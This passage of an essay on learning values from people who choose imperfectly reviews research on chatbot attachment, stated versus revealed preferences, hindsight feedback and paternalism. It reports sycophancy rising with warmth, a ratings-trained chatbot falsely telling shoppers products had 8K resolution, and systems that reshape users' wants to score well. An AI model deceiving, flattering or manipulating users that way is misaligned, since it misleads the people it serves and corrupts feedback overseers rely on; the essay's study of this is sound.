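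The researchers also classified each person by whether liking and sadness at parting had gone up or down. For 23 per cent, sadness rose while liking fell, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. That is below the roughly 28 per cent expected if the two changes were unrelated, since sadness rose for about 68 per cent of people and liking fell for about 41 per cent. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed the pattern. When people also discussed personal matters, it was one in 11. But sadness at parting is not the same as craving, since people are also sad to lose friends who are good for them.

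People liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical chatbot released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest.

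*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had chosen a companion for themselves. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the service more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. Heavy users spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of that association.

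The association is very small, and its direction is unclear. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were already becoming isolated. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped people to feel heard. The month-long trial found neither that benefit nor any clear harm from warmth. Its participants were ordinary adults who used the chatbot for a few minutes a day, so it cannot rule out harm to a vulnerable person who uses one for hours, or a benefit to someone with nobody else to talk to.

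The increased wish for future companionship is also a problem for a value learner. If a company later offers these people a companion and records that they accept, it will be measuring a preference that an earlier chatbot helped to create. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that this happens whenever people use an adaptive system for long, so designers should consider how a system changes what people want as well as whether it satisfies them. The paper offers a framework but no new data. People also acquire tastes from teachers and friends, and are often glad of it, so influence is not a defect by itself. But a system trained on its users' choices could score well by making their wants easier to satisfy, and nobody could tell from the choices that this had happened.

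### Past decisions and written instructions

A person could also tell an assistant what he wants, instead of leaving it to learn from what he does. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, such as a certain sum or a good chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, with their earlier choices on the screen to help. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new pairs of a similar kind. Ellis and Huang gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how many of the new choices it predicted:

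| Information about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices predicted as well as the written instructions if they came from the hard pairs or pairs designed to reveal common inconsistencies. Easy choices were less useful, presumably because most people make them the same way. The differences are modest, since three percentage points is less than half a question out of 13. The results for the AI-written instructions suggest that words can convey these preferences about as well as choices can, but that people have trouble putting their preferences into words.

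Results varied widely between people. Choices predicted better for 46 per cent of participants and instructions for 28 per cent, and there was no difference for the rest. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. When one agent was better and they had to pick one, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Ellis and Huang got similar main results with another model, GPT-5.4.

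The participants' choices were close to fully voluntary. Nobody threatened them, the screen showed the average payment and spread of each lottery, and everyone had passed a comprehension quiz. The prizes were small, so probably few participants felt strong emotion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that, when choices are close to fully voluntary, an assistant can learn as much from a few well-chosen decisions as from a paragraph of instructions.

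Faulty reasoning is the only defect that may have been common. Someone who prefers $30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $40 may also prefer a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The standard theory of rational choice rules out this combination, because the second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind, and the more inconsistencies a person showed, the greater the advantage of choices over instructions. An agent that learns from choices can reproduce such patterns without anyone describing them. It will do so whether the patterns are mistakes or reflect a real dislike of uncertainty, and participants were not asked whether they wanted them corrected.

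The measure of success also favours choices over stated wishes, because an agent succeeds when it predicts what the person chooses next. Suppose the smoker gives an assistant thirteen Monday receipts and the instruction "never buy me cigarettes". The receipts will better predict what he buys next Monday, while the instruction will better predict what he would choose on Sunday for the following day. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what someone truly prefers when present bias leads them to act against what they say, and they leave such cases to later research.

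The smoker's assistant may act differently depending on which company made it. When agents had both kinds of information and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent.

The experiment also avoided the problem of pressure, because the agent saw both lotteries in every pair and knew what each person had turned down. A bank statement lists what people paid for but not what else they could have chosen. If the care worker who borrowed £300 to repair her car had nowhere else to borrow, an assistant that learned from her statements might arrange the same expensive loan the next time the car broke down, even if a cheaper lender had since opened nearby. A system can learn a good deal about someone's attitude to risk from two choices between lotteries, but it would learn almost nothing about which lenders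 she prefers from twenty loans if only one lender would lend to her.

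## Proposals for learning values from people who choose imperfectly

Researchers and philosophers have proposed several ways for a system to learn from people without assuming that everything they do reflects what they want. Three cases help test these proposals. An assistant that does the smoker's shopping must decide whether to buy cigarettes on Monday, after he paid on Sunday to get rid of them. A robot surgeon on Captain Ahab's ship must decide whether to press the hot iron to his leg while he begs it not to. The care worker asks her assistant to borrow £300 for thirty days, which will cost her £72.

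### Giving some choices less weight

The simplest proposal keeps the noisy choice rule but gives each choice a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how voluntary it was. If $w_i$ is the weight of choice $i$, the engineer looks for the reward function that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \ln P(c_i),$$

where $P(c_i)$ is the probability that the rule gives to what the person actually did. A choice with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much as a free and careful one.

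Giving less weight to flawed choices works best when the flaw is easy to see and the person has also made better choices. Suppose a woman orders a £400 coat at two in the morning after a wedding and sends it back, but has kept every coat she chose during the day. An assistant that gives the night-time order little weight will learn her taste in coats faster.

The inference about whether the smoker wants to smoke depends on how the engineer weights his choices. Over ten weeks he pays his neighbour on nine Sundays and buys a packet on nine Mondays, so with equal weights he seems indifferent. If she halves the weight of Monday's choices because of his craving, the total is 9.5 against smoking and 5.5 for it. If she instead halves the weight of Sunday's choices because he underestimates his cravings in advance, the totals are reversed and the assistant buys the cigarettes.

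The method also works only if the data include better choices. If the engineer has only the Monday receipts, halving all their weights leaves her estimate unchanged at nine to one. Assuming a lower $k$ for those days would be worse, because halving $k$ doubles the estimated strength of his preference.

Ahab's plea would get a low weight because he is terrified and has no time to think, so the robot would burn him. But a voluntary choice also requires knowledge of the relevant facts. If those include what the iron feels like, Ahab knows more while he is under it than when he is grateful afterwards. Two of the conditions for voluntary choice then favor different choices, and the engineer has to decide which condition matters more.

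The essay *Normative assumptions* explains why more data would not remove this difficulty. Engineers could train a system to discount biased or dishonest answers if they had examples labelled as such, but they would have to get the labels from people, whose judgments may also be biased. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to economists who exclude choices made under distorting conditions. A list of preferences doesn't show which conditions are distorting, so the economists have to bring in a view about what is good for people.

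A defender of weighting can reply that some labels require much less judgment than others. Whether the care worker knew she would owe £372 is a question of fact, and her assistant can ask her. Once she knows the figure, her next answer is informed, and the assistant no longer has to guess how much to discount the first one. No similar question would establish whether a craving disqualifies the smoker's choice.

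### Asking people which wants to act on

The assistant could ask the smoker which of his wants he would like it to serve. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't. A recommender that looks only at behaviour will treat that film like any other he enjoys.

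Ashton and Franklin also distinguish disliking a preference from wanting to lose it. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. But someone with a guilty pleasure may be happy to keep it. The smoker's assistant should therefore ask the smoker whether he wants help to stop, rather than infer it from his embarrassment.

They suggest that a recommender ask permission before showing people something likely to change their preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. It could also tell users what it has learned about them. If it has inferred that a man likes 1970s musicals and he disagrees, it can treat his having watched them as an anomaly.

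The best reason to ask people about their meta-preferences is that these tend to be more stable than their preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But the smoker may give one answer on Sunday and another on Monday. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could manipulate meta-preferences too, and say nobody knows how easy this would be. A partial safeguard is to have someone who gains nothing from the answers ask the questions.

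An engineer can also treat the limits that people set for themselves as data. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the noisy rule to many kinds of feedback and points out that choosing one kind over another is itself informative. A woman who switches a robot off when she could have nudged its arm probably thinks a nudge would not be enough. The paper models this as two noisy choices, first of the kind of feedback and then of the particular correction. Similarly, if the smoker blocks cigarettes from his shopping when he could have left them off the list, he probably expects to want them on Monday and objects to that now.

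The gym members who signed contracts both to go more and to go less show that such evidence can be unreliable. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), an article on people's choices about personal data, suggests a test that could help. People who know they will face temptation should value commitment, whereas people who are unsure about the future should value flexibility. People who recognise neither problem will probably pay for neither. On Sunday the assistant could offer the smoker both a block on Monday's cigarettes and, separately, a guarantee that he can still order them. Buying the block and turning down the guarantee would be fairly good evidence that he fears temptation, but the assistant would learn little if he bought both.

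Even when a person genuinely wants a limit, someone has to decide how strict it should be. *SwitchTube* (2026) calls finding the right level of strictness a universal challenge for tools that enforce a person's present goals on their future self. If the smoker can lift the block with one tap, he will remove it by Monday afternoon. If he can't lift it at all, it will still bind him after he has changed his mind for good reasons. The designers favour what he wanted on Sunday if a new block starts immediately but takes a week to remove, and what he wants on Monday if he can remove it immediately.

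A limit such as "don't borrow at a cost of more than £50 until I've spoken to my sister" would protect the care worker if she had misread the price. But if she understood the price and wanted to avoid asking her sister, she would have to remove the limit before borrowing. If Ahab had signed a request like that of Schelling's patient who was allergic to anaesthetics, the robot could follow it. He left no instructions, so the robot would have to ask him for his meta-preference while he was looking at the iron.

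### Asking after the consequences are known

People often judge a decision more accurately once they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbot training. People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know whether it was good, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, postpones the rating:

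1. A user asks the chatbot for advice and makes a decision.
2. A second AI model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television the user bought has the features they need.
3. An evaluator sees this outcome and then rates the advice.
4. The developers train the chatbot to earn these later ratings.

The simulated outcome does not have to be perfectly accurate. Its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot cannot improve its rating by exaggerating.

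Liang and colleagues trained small language models in this way to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model played the users and evaluators, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. For comparison, they trained other chatbots on ratings given before the outcome. As that training went on, the simulated users grew more satisfied but made worse decisions. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three available had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them had it, while the one trained with hindsight answered truthfully.

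The researchers then tested two of the shopping chatbots with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot about them. Participants rated the service once after deciding and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret. The table also gives a score for how good each decision was. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored 1 if it was the cheapest one available, and less if the participant overpaid.

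| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned the outcome, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one, the hindsight model. That model also made fewer things up on a separate test, although its training covered only shopping.

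The experiment is good evidence that hindsight helps when people lack a fact. It is not evidence about people whose wants conflict, because the researchers told participants what to want. Participants also chose from a few set questions and received answers the chatbots had written in advance. The training used no human ratings. Smart and colleagues worry that replacing human judges with language models may leave people with fewer ways to dispute the values in the system.

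Hindsight feedback works best in the care worker's case. If a simulation showed her the £372 bill and it surprised her, she would rate the advice poorly, and her assistant would learn to state the full cost. If she had understood the price, she would probably still be satisfied thirty days later, because she had kept £500 in wages. But she would report the same satisfaction if no other lender would accept her, so the assistant would not learn to look for a cheaper one.

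Asking the smoker later gives more weight to the preferences he has then. By Tuesday the pleasure is over and he is suffering the harm, so he may regret even a cigarette that gave him 6 units of pleasure and only 5 of harm. Kanwal and Tran discuss an analysis that finds this problem in many training methods. Methods that imitate people favour the preferences people had at the start, systems that maximise engagement favour the preferences they have in the moment, and human feedback favours the ones they have later.

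A robot that learned from Ahab's gratitude would burn the next patient too, although Schelling doubted that such thanks proved anything. A robot trained on patients' later ratings could also get high ratings by giving them a drug that erased their memory of pain without reducing the pain. To catch this, the engineer could also ask for ratings during the operation, but would then have to decide how to weigh two sincere but opposite ratings from Ahab.

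### What a better-informed person would want

Some philosophers define a person's good by what the person would want with more knowledge and better reasoning. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on this view clear fluids are what is good for Lonnie.

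This ideal adviser has to say what he would want for his actual self, not for his ideal self. Someone who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia, but he might well want his ignorant self to buy one.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what all of humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In a simple case, a man chooses box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would serve his wish better than following his choice.

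Yudkowsky recognised that harder cases might have no clear answer. He used "spread" for uncertainty about what a person would come to want, "muddle" for contradictions among a person's wishes, and "distance" for how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now. He wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and to be more cautious where spread or muddle was large.

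The care worker is like the man with the boxes if she thinks she will owe £302.40. Her assistant can tell her the real figure, so it does not need to simulate a perfect adviser. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a similar approach for less settled wants. A language model asks people questions that help them reflect, and the system learns from what they say after thinking. However, the questions may influence the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the two figures give the same information.

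In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel argued that an idealised version of a person may be unable to judge what is good for the actual person. To compare two lives fairly, the idealised adviser would need to know what living each one is like. But some experiences depend on not having lived in other ways. Someone who has spent years in a big city cannot experience life in an Amish community as a person who has known nothing else does. The adviser would have to forget the city to experience Amish life that way, but then he could not compare the two. Sobel also worried that the adviser might find his ordinary self so limited that he would think of that self's life as we would think of life with severe brain damage.

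Ahab's adviser faces the same problem. He may beg like Ahab if he feels the iron while he is deciding, and he may be as biased as the recovered Ahab if he only remembers it. The smoker's adviser would have to be "vividly" informed about both Monday's craving and Tuesday's cough, and his advice might depend on which he thought about last. Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wish we were seems to favour what the smoker wants on Sunday, when he wishes he were different.

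One reply to Sobel is that people often give friends good advice about lives they have never led, so an adviser may not need to experience everything. Another is to consult several idealised versions of a person and act only where they agree. This would help the care worker, since all her idealised versions would want her to know the price. But if Ahab's disagreed, the robot would do nothing and he would die, which only some of them would want.

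### Aiming at something other than preferences

Some researchers conclude that an assistant should not try to satisfy preferences at all, even corrected ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and their preferences change with time and circumstances.
2. A single reward function can still work for a narrow task, if people are willing to trade off everything that matters in it on one scale.
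3. An assistant that helps with many parts of life would have to choose between preferences that conflict.
4. People who want different things can still agree on what a good assistant should do.
5. So developers should build such an assistant to meet the standards of its role, and everyone affected should have a say in those standards.

The care worker's case supports this argument. A good financial assistant would tell her the total cost of the loan and ask whether anyone could lend to her more cheaply. This helps whether she is informed, desperate or confused, so the assistant can start without knowing which she is.

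The standard is less useful when the role is in doubt. A personal shopper would buy the smoker's cigarettes, a nurse would offer help with quitting, and a friend might mention Sunday's promise. Deciding which of these the assistant resembles largely determines what it will do. The robot surgeon could follow medical law, which would let a competent Ahab refuse, but it would then have to accept the law's judgment about whether terror makes him incompetent. Powerful groups may also have too much influence over the standards. The best reply is that people can read a published standard and campaign to change it, whereas they may never see the reward function a company has inferred for them.

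Edelman and colleagues want systems to use "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person as well as what they chose. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, a preference ranking does not show whether she is ambitious or pressured by her family. A thick model might record that she values her health because she wants to be there for her children. An assistant might also discover that a user who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment more than the longest possible life.

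A related experiment, *What are human values* (2024), asked a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive topics, including how a chatbot should advise someone considering an abortion. Participants stated the values they thought should guide the answer and judged which values were wiser. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the result was fair even if their own value did not win. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them as experts. These results show that people liked the process, but not that a chatbot built on it would serve them better.

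Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that most work on thick models is still theoretical. They want the models to separate real values from passing fads and addictions, but doing so assumes an answer to the smoker's problem. The smoker may be addicted, but he may also value ten minutes on the doorstep with a friend. Edelman and colleagues can reply that the assistant should ask for his reasons, which he can explain and reconsider in a way that he can't with a receipt. A thick model could record both Ahab's love of life and his horror of pain, but it would not establish which should take priority.

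The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some choices are hard for a different reason. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose a man cannot say that teaching would be a better or a worse career for him than gardening. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for teaching would make it better. If he still cannot say that teaching is better with the extra £100, they were not equal. Chang thinks people can resolve such choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to pursue it. In "Human in the Loop!" (2024), she argues that AI systems should leave hard choices to people.

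This answer works well for someone choosing a career, who can take their time and live with the result. An assistant that followed it could explain what the smoker's choice involves and ask him to commit, but on Sunday he might commit to abstaining and on Monday to smoking. If the robot left the choice to Ahab, it would be obeying the Ahab who begs. The care worker's choice is hard only if she knows the price and has another way to borrow, so her assistant would first have to find out whether both are true.

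In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran would instead regulate how a system changes what people want. They propose that a system should

- avoid creating lasting conflict between a person's urges, goals and values
- avoid outcomes that the person would later reject
- limit how much and how fast it changes what the person wants
- avoid making factual errors worse
- keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

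The third limit needs a baseline, because people's wants also change without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had tested a similar limit in simulations. They allowed only "safe shifts" in preferences, such as those that might occur if the system did not interfere. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes, so a limit on change also needs information about meta-preferences.

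The smoker example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose he would smoke on nine Mondays out of ten without help, and the limit lets the assistant change that number by at most two. The assistant could help him cut down to seven but would then have to stop, even if he wanted to quit completely. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, and that designers must also judge which changes are improvements.

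Their other limits involve similar judgments. The rule about later rejection depends on when the robot asks Ahab, since he would reject the iron during the burning and accept it a month later. Keeping his options open favours burning him, because he will have none if he dies. The rule about factual errors is too weak for the care worker's case. It forbids the assistant to make her misunderstanding worse, but allows rather than requires the assistant to correct it.

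### Refusing, delaying and asking again

Each of these proposals could lead to paternalism, because the assistant might override what somebody asks for. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that would help people flourish, raises the questions of who has the standing to decide what flourishing is and who is owed accountability if such a system fails. It gives no rule for when a system may resist someone's wishes.

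Other researchers are more definite about how an assistant should respond to risky choices. *SIGMA* (2026) contains a specification for an assistant that should point out risks a user may not have considered and then respect the user's choice. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that chatbots should owe their users a fiduciary duty. It would let a chatbot answer someone who asks for advice on the best vape, and refuse only requests that are illegal or highly unethical. The chatbot might also consider how likely and severe the harm is, and whether it affects anyone else. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) recommends warning people or suggesting a safer option. It calls this soft paternalism, although Feinberg's version also allows force.

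A warning is enough for the care worker if she has misread the price. The smoker already knows what a warning would tell him, so his assistant has to choose between buying the cigarettes and doing something stronger. If it overrides him, it should be able to give a reason that he could show to be wrong. It could say "You asked me on Sunday not to buy these", and he could answer that he has changed his mind or was joking. He couldn't contest "Your $\beta$ is 0.5" if the assistant treats every objection he makes on Monday as further evidence of bias. In Feinberg's example, even a man whom a policeman stops from chopping off his own hand gets a hearing, and the smoker deserves at least as much.

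The assistant could refuse a request, wait before carrying it out, or ask again later. The effects differ a great deal between the three people:

| Response | Smoker | Care worker | Ahab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse what the person asks | Protects him if he is present-biased, and frustrates him if he is not | She may lose £500 in wages | He suffers the iron and probably lives |
| Wait before acting | He can cancel when the craving passes | A few minutes to read the price costs little, but a week could cost her the wages | He may die while the robot waits |
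| Ask again later | He may answer differently on another day | She can say whether the loan was worth it, but only after paying | He can answer only if he has survived |

Delaying the smoker's cigarettes suits him better than refusing to supply them. Suppose the assistant delivers cigarettes a day after he orders them. If he wants to smoke on Monday only because of present bias, he won't order them, just as he would decline the engineer's offer of a cigarette for Wednesday. If smoking is worth it to him even without the bias, he will order them and wait a day. The assistant doesn't need to know which case is true to use the delay, but refusing would be a mistake in the second case. The smoker can still walk to the shop, so the delay works only if the walk puts him off or he wants the delay to work.

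*Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) recommends waiting periods and similar obstacles for people who have clear goals and really want to change. The smoker's consent therefore matters. A delay he chose on Sunday, and can cancel with a day's notice, is much easier to justify than one a company added because its model classified him as an addict.

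Asking again works best when the assistant can vary the circumstances. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, lists replies that return a decision to the user, such as asking what matters most to them or saying that the choice is theirs. The smoker's assistant could ask on a Wednesday whether he wants to keep the delay, and again on a Monday the following month. If he keeps it both times, the assistant has good evidence that he wants it. If his answer always depends on the day, the assistant should tell him so and let him decide what to do about it, although the day it tells him may also affect what he decides.
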